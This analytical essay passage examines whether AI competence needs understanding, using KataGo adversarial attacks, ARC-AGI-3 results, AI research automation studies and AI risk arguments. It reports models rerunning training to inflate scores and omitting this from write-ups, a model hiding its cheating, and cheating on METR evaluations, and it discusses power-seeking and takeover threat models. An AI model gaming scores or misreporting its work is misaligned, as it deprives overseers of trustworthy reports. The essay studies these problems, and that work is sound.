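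Someone also has to understand enough to build the checker. In mathematics, this can take far less understanding than solving the problem. People have written a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports, without knowing how to prove it. But they had to understand the statement, because a small mistake in formalizing it can change its meaning. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. An obvious way to write it in Lean is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An AI could correctly prove that this version is false, and someone who misread the result would think the AI had disproved Fermat's Last Theorem.

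Buzzard found a simpler gap in OpenAI's October release. For about 38 of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main result, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. For some theorems, even the statement is hard to check. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of symmetry. The definitions in its statement take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked all the difficult ones. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

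Outside mathematics, defining success at a task often takes most of the understanding needed to achieve it. Someone who could write a program that reliably recognised good notes of a doctor's visit would already know what a doctor needs to be told, and when. An AI could write that program, but if the same model also wrote the notes, it might omit allergies from the notes and fail to make the program check for them. A person can check the notes instead, and the results may be very good, but the competence then belongs to the person and the AI together. To be competent at such tasks alone, an AI would need a good enough checker of its own, which would require much of the understanding that checking was meant to replace.

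## Whether working methods carry over to new situations

At sea level, an egg takes about ten minutes to hard-boil. A cook who knows this rule and nothing else about boiling can use it for years. If she moves to a village at 3,000 metres, her eggs come out soft, because the lower air pressure makes water boil at about 90°C instead of 100°C. The water bubbles as it always did, so she can't tell by looking at the pan that anything has changed.

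The brittleness objection to premise 4 is that a method used without understanding works only until a condition it depends on changes, and the user can't see the change. Examples are the navy's switch from lemons to limes and the taxi model that had learned only shortest routes and failed when forced to take detours.

But the cook will find out that the first egg is undercooked when she cracks it, and she can boil the next one for longer without knowing about air pressure. The objection is therefore strongest where the user can't see the failure either, or where a single failure would do serious harm. Someone who understood pressure would have boiled the first egg for longer, and could also predict that a pressure cooker shortens the time. Richens and Everitt proved that an agent needs causal knowledge like this to choose well immediately after a wide range of changes.

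### Skill and the ability to acquire skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that a program's skill at a task is weak evidence of its intelligence, because designers can give it skill by building in their own knowledge or by letting it practise almost without limit. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. Two people who play chess equally well have very different abilities to learn if one needed 500 games to reach that level and the other needed 50,000.

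Willison quotes Chollet as saying that memorisation can't cope with novelty. That is close to true by definition if memorising means storing separate answers. But methods usually cover more than the cases they came from. The cook's rule works for eggs she has never seen, in kitchens she has never visited, and a scribe can write up a new conversation. So the kind of novelty matters, and the best-studied failure involves a program that had already coped with an enormous amount of novelty.

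### A superhuman Go program with a blind spot

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to control more of it than the other. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Programs have beaten the best human players since 2016. KataGo, a very strong program that anyone can download, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then looks ahead from the most promising moves.

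In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program played against a fixed copy of KataGo and, while planning its moves, could check how KataGo's network would reply. It first learned to get KataGo to pass too early, when KataGo was behind under the scoring rules used for computer Go. It won 99.9 per cent of games this way when KataGo played without search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and trained the program again.

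The new attacker places some stones where KataGo will surround them with a ring of its own stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe and doesn't protect it until too late, so it loses a huge group and usually the game. The attacker won more than 97 per cent of games when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level. When KataGo made ten million search steps before every move, the attacker still won 72 per cent.

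The attacking program beat KataGo without being good at Go. Amateurs beat it easily, and its training took less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. Human experts can also learn its encircling strategy and use it, without a computer's help, to beat several superhuman programs consistently.

Few rings like this probably came up in KataGo's training, because it played against a copy of itself, and a strong player has little reason to waste stones on such a plan. Its judgement of which groups were safe implicitly depended on having a sensible opponent, which the rules of Go don't guarantee.

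### Three attempts to repair it

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with rings in them. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair and two of their own. In one they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, a vision transformer, in case the original type was to blame. They then trained new attackers against each repaired program. Most of the attackers that won reliably used some version of the encircling strategy, including all of those in this table:

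| Version of the program | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, before repairs | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in December 2023, after practice with rings | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo in May 2024, after more such practice | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| With a different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

The retrained KataGo no longer lost to the original attacker, and new attackers often needed more training or won fewer games. One of them won 81 per cent of games against the program from the nine rounds when that program made 512 search steps per move, but only 4 per cent when it made 4,096.

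Yet the repaired programs seem to have learned only about particular rings. The attackers won again by changing the size of the ring or the stones inside it, changes that make little difference to a person. Tseng and colleagues note that the defense is easy to explain to a novice. A novice who understands that a ring can be captured like any other group can apply this to rings of every shape. KataGo had far more examples than a novice and still didn't learn this general idea, which makes it one of the clearest known cases of skill without understanding.

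Rings weren't KataGo's only weakness. Another attacker got the December 2023 version to give away two stones for no good reason, in a position where the rule against repeating earlier positions stopped it from capturing a stone in return. The attacker won 91 per cent of games when KataGo used 512 search steps per move, although KataGo's network receives information about which moves that rule forbids. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website about the research, reports that Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, also learned to beat KataGo this way.

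The newest version that Tseng and colleagues tested is from May 2024, so today's KataGo may be harder to beat. They found it easy to defend against any one fixed attack, and think that practice against a large enough collection of attacks might protect a program fully. They also suggest letting the program change during an attack. KataGo's network stays the same from game to game, so it can lose repeatedly in the same way. A professional who lost twice to a beginner would, like the cook, use the failures as evidence and study what the beginner was doing. An AI agent can also use its earlier failures as evidence if they stay in its input.

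### Reworded sums and long puzzles

Early tests of language models gave results similar to those with the rings. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple changed the names and numbers in school maths problems or added a remark that didn't affect the answer. In one problem, a man picks kiwis on three days, and five of the last day's kiwis are smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total. Every model they tested did worse when the problems included irrelevant remarks, and the weakest lost more than half of its accuracy. These results explain why many people came to see language models as brittle, but the models are now two years old and developers have replaced them several times.

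In a more famous test, *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Parshin Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave models four kinds of puzzle that they could gradually lengthen without changing the rules. These included the Towers of Hanoi and a river crossing, in which pairs of people must cross in a small boat without certain people ever being left together. Models that wrote out their reasoning did no better than ordinary ones on the easiest puzzles but clearly better on somewhat harder ones. Past a certain length, both kinds failed almost every time. The reasoning models also wrote less reasoning as they approached that point, though they had plenty of room to write more. Putting the solution method for the Towers of Hanoi in the prompt hardly helped.

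Many readers took this as proof that the models only imitated reasoning. Alex Lawsen soon replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed the AI model Claude Opus as co-author. Lawsen objected that the longest solutions would exceed the models' output limits, and that models sometimes stopped early and said that the pattern continued. When models could answer with a short program that prints the moves, they did well on 15 discs. He also pointed out that some of the river crossings were impossible, because six or more pairs can't all get across in a boat that holds three, yet the researchers had marked the models wrong for failing to solve them.

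Lawsen later said that the reply was partly a joke and contained mistakes, but the objection about river crossings is correct. The objection about output limits explains less. Ten discs require 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens at roughly ten tokens per move. The models could write 64,000 tokens, so the limit matters only from about 12 or 13 discs, but they were already failing at ten.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated both tests with some changes. Models still had trouble with about eight discs, even when they were allowed to solve the puzzle in stages. But when the researchers used only river crossings that had solutions, models solved some with more than 100 pairs. A long solution can be easy if it repeats a simple routine, so the length of a solution is a poor measure of how much insight a puzzle takes.

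Small slips could explain much of the failure on the Towers of Hanoi. If a model gets each move right 99.5 per cent of the time and can't correct a mistake, it will solve the puzzle with five discs (31 moves) 86 per cent of the time, with eight discs (255 moves) 28 per cent of the time, and with ten discs (1,023 moves) less than 1 per cent of the time. Few people could write out 1,023 moves without an error either. Including the method in the prompt hardly helped, which also suggests that the models' problem was carrying it out. Meyerson and colleagues later got a small model through a million moves by having it make one move at a time and choosing each move by a vote among its answers. *The Illusion of Thinking* is therefore better evidence that models make mistakes in individual steps than that they can't handle new problems, since the Towers of Hanoi is among the best-known puzzles in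 programming and was certainly in their training data.

### Games that nobody has played before

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a test for novelty, to go with his definition of intelligence. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns one grid into the other, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which introduced a harder version, reports that the best models scored 3 per cent in May 2025. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85 per cent in this year's competition and that the winner reached 91.25 per cent.

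A high score on ARC can still come from practice. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, explains in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that a developer can have a model invent millions of similar tasks, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results, until most tasks on the real test resemble something it has seen. The foundation suspects this has happened, intentionally or not. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning matched numbers to ARC's colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours.

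For its next test, ARC-AGI-3, the foundation set up a small studio to invent new video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a handful of controls, but gets no instructions and isn't told how to win. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The foundation deliberately made the games used for official scores different from the 25 that anyone can play. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only those that at least two of them finished, which is what it means when it says that people can solve all of the games.

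The test scores a model on each level by dividing the number of actions a typical successful person needs by the number the model needs, then squaring the result. A model that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25 per cent, and one that needs more than five times as many has to stop. Trying things at random therefore scores almost nothing.

When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, at 0.5 per cent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup and 99.9 per cent on an adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became the first model to reach 100 per cent, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup,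 where Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2 per cent.

The two setups differ mainly in what the model can remember. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup also keeps its private reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the history when it gets too long. OpenAI had argued for both changes in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official setup at the time discarded an earlier model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on those games, which makes a score of 100 per cent look even more impressive.

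The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports the foundation's reply that a standard setup allows fair comparisons between companies. That is a good reason to keep the standard scores, but the adapted scores are better evidence of what a system can do, since people normally use these models with such a memory. The adapted setup also contains no hints about how to play.

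GPT-6 Astra had to find its own methods, but some other setups do contain hints. Methods that people had designed for familiar games often failed on unfamiliar ones, as Chollet would predict. Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to write software that would help models play, and they developed it on three of the public games. With one team's software, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on a different game.

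### Understanding or better methods

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96 per cent of the levels, and about half as many on average, so it must have predicted a great deal instead of relying on trial and error. Its notes also suggest this, because they record where objects are, what each control does and which actions to take next, in a shorthand that it made up for each game.

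When ARC Prize also let GPT-6 Astra write and run programs, it built simulations of the games. For a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding a route, then added rules for fighting and for the guards' patrols. It wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. A simulation like this can show what would happen after a given move, such as whether a guard will be in the way if the player waits one turn. In the working sense of understanding, GPT-6 Astra came to understand this game fairly well, though its understanding is limited to the rules.

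It also had methods for getting there: it explored, wrote down what it found, and built, tested and revised a model of the game. These methods don't depend on any one game, so they are the methods for finding methods that a defender of premise 4 has to supply. Tufa Labs won a prize in June with a much smaller open model that used a similar method, treating each game as a programming problem and writing and running code to play it (ARC Prize, 2026).

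The answer is therefore probably both, which is a problem for the claim that understanding is unnecessary. The best current system handles new games by quickly building a good model of them. One could fairly reply that it needs no understanding at the start and little insight into why its methods of exploration work. But this leaves only the weaker claim that such a system could be competent without understanding each new situation in advance, while acquiring a lot of understanding as it went.

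The score also leaves out how much a model thinks, because the foundation counts only actions in the game. A model can consider and reject any number of wrong ideas between moves without affecting its score, so GPT-6 Astra may work harder than people do to reach its understanding.

Practice is another possible explanation. OpenAI could have trained the model on many invented games, which would have made learning an unfamiliar game a familiar task. This would matter less than it did for the grid puzzles, because learning how to learn new games is a real and useful ability, but it might not extend far beyond games. Marcus, who has campaigned for years for AI with explicit models of the world, is delighted in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the system builds them. But he calls the robustness of this ability "THE key question" and expects trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world.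 ARC Prize agrees that the result doesn't prove general intelligence, since the games are small, have fixed rules and a definite end, and involve no chance.

The games also test brittleness differently from the Go attacks, because a person who starts one knows that she doesn't know the rules, so she explores. KataGo's opponent seemed to be playing ordinary Go, so KataGo had no reason to explore. ARC-AGI-3 is strong evidence that AI can now handle situations that are obviously new, but much weaker evidence that it can handle situations that look familiar when something important has changed. A better test of that ability would let a model master a game and then change one rule without telling it. A model that checks its predictions against what happens, as GPT-6 Astra did in the maze, should have a good chance of noticing the change.

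### Errors, high scores and strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against the kind of reasoning that would take KataGo's defeats as proof that it was never really good at Go. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and consider it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments, which is close to what general competence means here. Because there are vast numbers of possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to weight them, they conclude that there is no single scale from less to more intelligent.

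An absurd mistake shows that an AI system has a blind spot, but it places the system below people who wouldn't make that mistake only if intelligence is a single scale. AI systems work very differently from human brains, so they should have different blind spots, and people will find some of their errors bizarre. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this "strange intelligence", and they apply the same reasoning to success. People who do well on IQ tests may tend to do well at some other things, but we can't assume that those abilities go together in an AI.

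*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, draws a different conclusion from similar facts. It reports that people and AI find different ARC tasks hard, and that AI could fail tasks that people found easy. It concludes that AI relied on surface features instead of abstract reasoning. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would say that this shows only that AI differs from people. The survey's kind of explanation seems right for KataGo, because the repaired programs failed on changes that a general idea would have covered. But that conclusion rests on a series of related failures, and one strange error would not have supported it.

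Human errors are a good test of the argument, because people can also fail when someone rewords a problem, yet nobody doubts that they are generally competent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention optical illusions, but psychologists have found worse errors. In a puzzle that Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People have to say which cards they must turn over to check the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel with an odd number would break the rule, but usually no more than about one person in ten gets it right. In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students the same problem as a check on whether anyone drinking beer was under age, and about three-quarters solved it.

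Experts also have blind spots in their own field. In 2013, Trafton Drew and colleagues added a picture of a gorilla to lung scans and asked 24 radiologists to look for signs of cancer. Twenty of them didn't notice the gorilla, but that doesn't mean they couldn't read scans.

So Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that an obvious error doesn't disprove great general ability. But it also matters whether the error can be corrected once it is known. A radiologist who hears about the gorilla can find it at once, and someone who knows that an illusion makes two equal lines look different can use a ruler. KataGo, by contrast, lost to a new ring after practising against old ones. How much an error matters also depends on what the system is used for. KataGo's blind spot hardly affects someone who uses it to study ordinary games, but it would be disastrous for someone who bet money on it beating every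 opponent.

People's blind spots also differ. Four of the radiologists saw the gorilla, so a hospital that consulted several of them would have had a fair chance of hearing about it. Consulting a second copy of KataGo would not have helped, because it would have misjudged the same ring.

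## What this means for the route to general AI and its dangers

GPT-6 Astra has methods for learning unfamiliar games, which is some evidence for premise 4, that a system with working methods for enough goals, including new ones, is generally competent. But games give the player a score and allow repeated attempts. Outside games, a system may run out of suitable methods, and people disagree about what it would need then.

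### Artificial general cleverness

In December 2025, the leading mathematician Terence Tao wrote that he doubted current tools could reach genuine general intelligence, but that a weaker "artificial general cleverness" was becoming a reality. He meant the ability to solve broad classes of complex problems by fairly ad hoc means. These may include random guesses, brute-force search or tricks reused from training data, and any single attempt may be wrong. Strict checking then removes the failures, on a scale no person could match. Tao compares the effect to a magic trick, which is less amazing once you know how it works.

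This is close to premises 3 and 4 combined. Tao thinks cleverness and intelligence tend to go together in people but much less in AI tools, so a clever answer from a machine is weaker evidence of intelligence than the same answer from a person.

Earlier in 2026, Klowden and Tao still considered deep conjectures out of reach for an AI working entirely alone, though they expected AI to become a great help with them. By autumn, AI had produced hundreds of new results, many from a single prompt, as well as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge guided. These results fit Tao's description because mathematics has the best means of checking results, but they don't settle whether "cleverness" is still the right word. Klowden and Tao had also suggested testing whether an AI can coherently explain and defend the thinking behind its work.

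### Causal models and new concepts

The writer Sarah Constantin argued in 2023 that AI with real agency was more than ten years away. An agent needs a causal model to predict what its actions will lead to, and she doubted that language models would acquire one. Text mostly records what happened, whereas people learn causes largely by changing things and watching the result. She also thought an agent must be able to keep its goal when its concepts change. For example, an official who wants to rid London of bad air has to work out what to aim for after learning about bacteria. Nobody knew how to build a machine that could do this, and she didn't expect ordinary improvements to existing systems to lead to one.

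Richens and Everitt's theorem supports Constantin's view that causal models are necessary. Her doubts about where a machine would get one are less convincing now, because an agent that runs programs or plays games can change things and see the results. It is less clear whether AI can keep pursuing a goal when its concepts change, since few tests require it to.

Thane Ruthenis thinks generality is a single ability that a system either has or lacks, and compares it to Turing completeness in computers. A machine that meets this fairly simple condition can carry out any computation given enough time and memory, while one that just misses it can't. Ruthenis argues that people can similarly form a concept for anything they meet, such as a "market" for the behaviour of thousands of traders, and then plan with it. The world is too big for any mind to hold in detail, so an agent without this ability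 would eventually get stuck. If Ruthenis is right, developers could add methods for years with modest results, and then a system that gained this ability would quickly become far more capable.

The comparison shows that some abilities are all-or-nothing, but not that general intelligence is. Ordinary computers met the condition decades ago, apart from their limited memory, and that didn't make them good planners. Ruthenis accepts that general intelligence also needs a way to plan with new concepts, but planning ability seems to come in degrees.

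Gradual improvement can also look like a threshold. Suppose each method a system knows leads it to r new ones on average, and each of those leads to r more. Starting from one method, it ends up with 1/(1 − r) in total, which is 2 if r is 0.5, 10 if r is 0.9 and 100 if r is 0.99. Once r reaches 1, the total has no limit. A system could therefore improve smoothly for years and then start finding methods for almost everything, without gaining any new kind of ability.

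### Understanding as a by-product

Understanding may instead develop as a by-product of training for competence. A system can't store a separate answer for every case, so as the range of cases widens, it does better by representing what they have in common. The clock-face network came to do this, though its training rewarded only right answers. If understanding does develop this way, premise 4 may well be true, but a generally competent system would end up understanding a good deal.

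KataGo is the best evidence against relying on training for competence to produce understanding. It never learned to judge rings of stones properly, because misjudging them almost never hurt its results in training games. Such training seems to produce understanding only where success depends on it, and developers may not notice which situations their training leaves out.

### AI systems as AI researchers

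AI research is a good test of these views because it combines engineering, which is easy to check, with the invention of new methods, which often isn't. It also matters because many forecasts of explosive progress assume that AI will soon improve AI.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a technique for the later stages of a model's training. Each had 3,000 hours on the chips used to train AI. Epoch AI compared their techniques with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but this fell to 15 per cent after correcting for how much it slowed training. Sol also seems to have copied older methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve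 performance.

Both models overstated their results. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. If luck typically moves a score by one point up or down, the best of ten runs will be about a point and a half above the average, even if the method is useless. Both recognised in their working that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model being trained. Its write-up mentioned these reruns only in passing, and Sol's left out its own.

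This result shows a limit of general cleverness, because the models had a score to aim for and still failed. A score is most useful when a system can make thousands of quick attempts and the highest score reliably identifies the best method. Here each attempt took a lot of computing time, and luck could make a bad method look good. Inventing the method wasn't the only difficulty, since GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the human paper in training and neither fully matched its result. Astra did best by partly rebuilding the human method, without saying so.

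In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on tasks with no built-in score. They gave the main question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days to work and $3,000 to spend on the model. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that works with tables is given data unlike its training data. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

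The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and got crashed machines working again. Most collaborators the team surveyed beforehand hadn't expected this. The agents' first ideas were much like the original authors', but the agents tested them on small, often artificial datasets and soon dropped them. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals without success and concluded that no signal could work, which Viet Nguyen, one of the reviewers, called "a huge leap".

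The agents could consult an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, not by trying something different. Checking therefore seems to have been less of a problem than knowing what to do next, though the AI reviewer might have rejected good papers too. Knowing what to do next looks like the kind of ability that Constantin and Ruthenis think is missing. The agents' failure to try something different could also be a habit left over from training on shorter tasks, since both finished with more than half their money unspent.

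Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work. But GPT-5.6 Sol, running in different software, failed in nearly all the same ways on one of the questions.

Evidence from inside Anthropic, a leading AI company, looks very different. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research there. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement), reports METR's main conclusions. Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own work probably explained most of the speed-up, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it from growing. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in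 October 2026* (2026), so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

Both findings can be right if people choose the directions and AI does most of the rest. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* gives an example. It credits human researchers with a new training method that cut the time needed to train a small language model by 21 per cent. An AI system made a piece of code more than 15 per cent faster than the best human versions, but experts said its strategy resembled the best human ones and that it had carried it out better.

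If people still have to choose research directions, that limits how much AI can speed up research. If choosing takes a fifth of researchers' time and AI makes everything else instant, research can go at most five times faster. The limit may be much higher at Anthropic, which said in June that people there made only a single-digit percentage of such decisions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. But those few decisions may matter more than all the others.

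### What should happen next

If Tao's description is right, AI will progress fastest where checking is easy and strict, and it will stay much worse at choosing research questions until someone finds a good way to score them. The evidence so far fits this prediction. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

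Constantin's argument implies that this gap will remain no matter how much more of the same training developers do. Ruthenis would expect it to close suddenly, in many fields at once. If understanding is a by-product, the gap should shrink steadily as developers train models on longer and messier tasks.

There are signs that the gap is shrinking steadily. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, recall that AI failed every task when a researcher at Epoch first tried to hand over his job. In October, the best models averaged 65 per cent on a larger set of Epoch's ordinary tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects. The two sets of tasks differ, so this is only weak evidence for the by-product view. Repeating the research studies with new models and unpublished papers would be a better test, and both teams plan further rounds.

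### Harm without a plan

A system that understands little can still do harm. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, an essay in the form of a story, imagines a language model that has no wants, makes no plans and remembers nothing between answers. Its knowledge is a "pile of specific hacks", and its owner considers it safe. The owner asks how to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the owner asks for a better way, the model replies with a short program that would prompt it for ideas, prompt it for code to carry out each one, and run the code.

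The model writes a program that pursues a goal because such a program is often a good answer to the question, not because the model wants paperclips. The owner in the story sensibly doesn't run the program. If someone did, it might crash or place some annoying orders, but the essay also describes it growing into a network of self-improving programs that eventually kill everyone.

That ending is much more speculative than the beginning. As printed, the program misspells a variable, so it would prompt the model for code to carry out an empty suggestion, and it calls the model with a command that the model made up. A present-day agent could read the error messages and probably fix both mistakes, but the corrected program would still be far from an unstoppable system. A critic commenting on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* also objects to treating agency and the power to optimise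 as independent. Neither objection refutes the essay's smaller point that a model's lack of goals doesn't protect anyone if people run its output in a loop that has a goal. Developers now build such loops routinely.

Much of the harm from such systems would be blind: the system pursues its goal effectively, and nobody intends the damage. London's sewer authorities did this kind of harm when they cleared the cesspools into the Thames. Blind harm requires no deception or insight into people, and it grows with competence because a more effective system changes more things. Suppose 10,000 companies use the same model to write their software, and the model has learned an unsafe way to store passwords. All of them would then have the same weakness, whereas 10,000 programmers would have made different mistakes. A checker would catch this only if someone had thought to test for it.

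### Harm that needs a plan

Taking something that people are trying to protect is harder, because the system has to predict what they will do, avoid alarming them, and find another way when they block it. *Agents are dangerous* argues that agents are especially dangerous because they can search for ways to reach a goal anywhere their world model covers, and can use the same search to gain more power. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* notes that this tendency to seek power may be weak, or may not apply to the goals advanced AI is likely to have. It also discusses Eric Drexler's proposal that advanced AI could consist of many separate services instead of a power-seeking agent, though there may be pressures to build agents anyway.

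A system's lack of understanding offers some protection against planned harm. The system may get few tries, because people who notice a failed attempt will defend themselves better. The world-model theorems show that an agent needs accurate knowledge to achieve a many-step goal on its first attempt. But developers are training systems to do long tasks in changing conditions. If that training also produces understanding, this protection will weaken as the systems become more useful.

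Training can also produce behaviour that looks strategic but involves no planning. The OpenAI model that stopped mentioning its cheating need not have decided to deceive anyone, but the effect on its supervisors was the same as if it had.

### Why unreliable explanations weaken oversight

Supervisors rely on explanations because they can't examine everything. Suppose an agent does 1,000 jobs and takes a harmful shortcut in 20 of them, and its supervisor has time to examine 50. If the agent's reports mention the shortcuts, the supervisor can examine all 20 of those jobs. If the reports leave them out, a supervisor who examines 50 jobs at random will find one shortcut on average.

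Owen and Bye were in roughly this position. They couldn't tell how far the inflated results came from intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour, and had to check each result themselves. The cause matters for repairing the model but not for deciding whether to trust a report. A confused model might be expected to understate its results about as often as it overstates them, so consistent overstatement suggests that training rewarded reports for sounding successful.

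Reading the models' reasoning helped because it was more candid than their write-ups, but this may not always help as much. In tentative research, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that a newer model cheated less often in most tests but sometimes misdescribed its solutions.

Honest reports can also be hard to use. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating by their agents, which repeatedly dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. But David Africa, one of the reviewers, found the writing so hedged that it often obscured what the agent had done. A supervisor who can't follow a report has to either redo much of the work or trust the report.

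### Uneven ability and warning signs

AI abilities don't develop in the same order as human abilities, so an AI may become dangerous without first becoming fairly good at everything. A model may be bad at judging philosophical arguments and very good at finding flaws in software, so its failure at the first is no reason to worry less about the second. People may expect otherwise because they often judge danger by comparison with human development, in which a child who can't plan an afternoon can't plan a robbery.

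High benchmark scores can also mislead. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long people need to do the tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of this kind with figures from OpenAI's and Google's own work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Someone who looked only at the benchmark would expect models to do far more independent work than they actually do at these companies.

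In June 2026, METR (2026) obtained several measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon but considered none of them robust. R&D World reports that this was because the model cheated. METR still concluded, from test results OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend, that the model wasn't far more capable than its rivals. That was probably reasonable, but a trend is a poor way to detect the first model that departs from it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a later METR update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also describes these capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure".

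Agreeing on a warning sign in advance doesn't remove the problem. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has doubled the pace of progress from what it was before AI contributed much. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but hadn't seen the redacted evidence, and few people outside Anthropic can determine whether the company has crossed the threshold.

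### Whether brittleness protects people

There is a serious case that brittle systems couldn't do much against determined resistance. The owner in the paperclip story reasons that any disastrous plan the model invented would get some of the necessary details wrong. If a plan has 20 steps and the system gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, the plan works 12 per cent of the time. People resisting it would also look for weaknesses, as the researchers did with KataGo, and every copy of a model has the same blind spots. The system couldn't rely on a checker either, since nobody can score a plan for seizing power without trying it.

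This argument is strongest if each failure alerts people and they respond. If nobody notices the failures, 20 independent attempts at the same plan have about a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Finding a model's blind spot also takes time and access to the model. The researchers who beat KataGo could train against a fixed copy of it for as long as they needed, but people facing a hostile AI might not have a copy or enough time.

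The Go attacks also show that a brittle system can be a dangerous opponent, because a program that lost to amateurs beat KataGo by practising until it found a weakness. An attacker can often practise on computer systems in a similar way, by running a copy of the target's software and trying again until something works. Nobody can copy a government to practise on, so brittleness probably protects people better against an AI that has to outmanoeuvre them than against one that only has to break into their computers.
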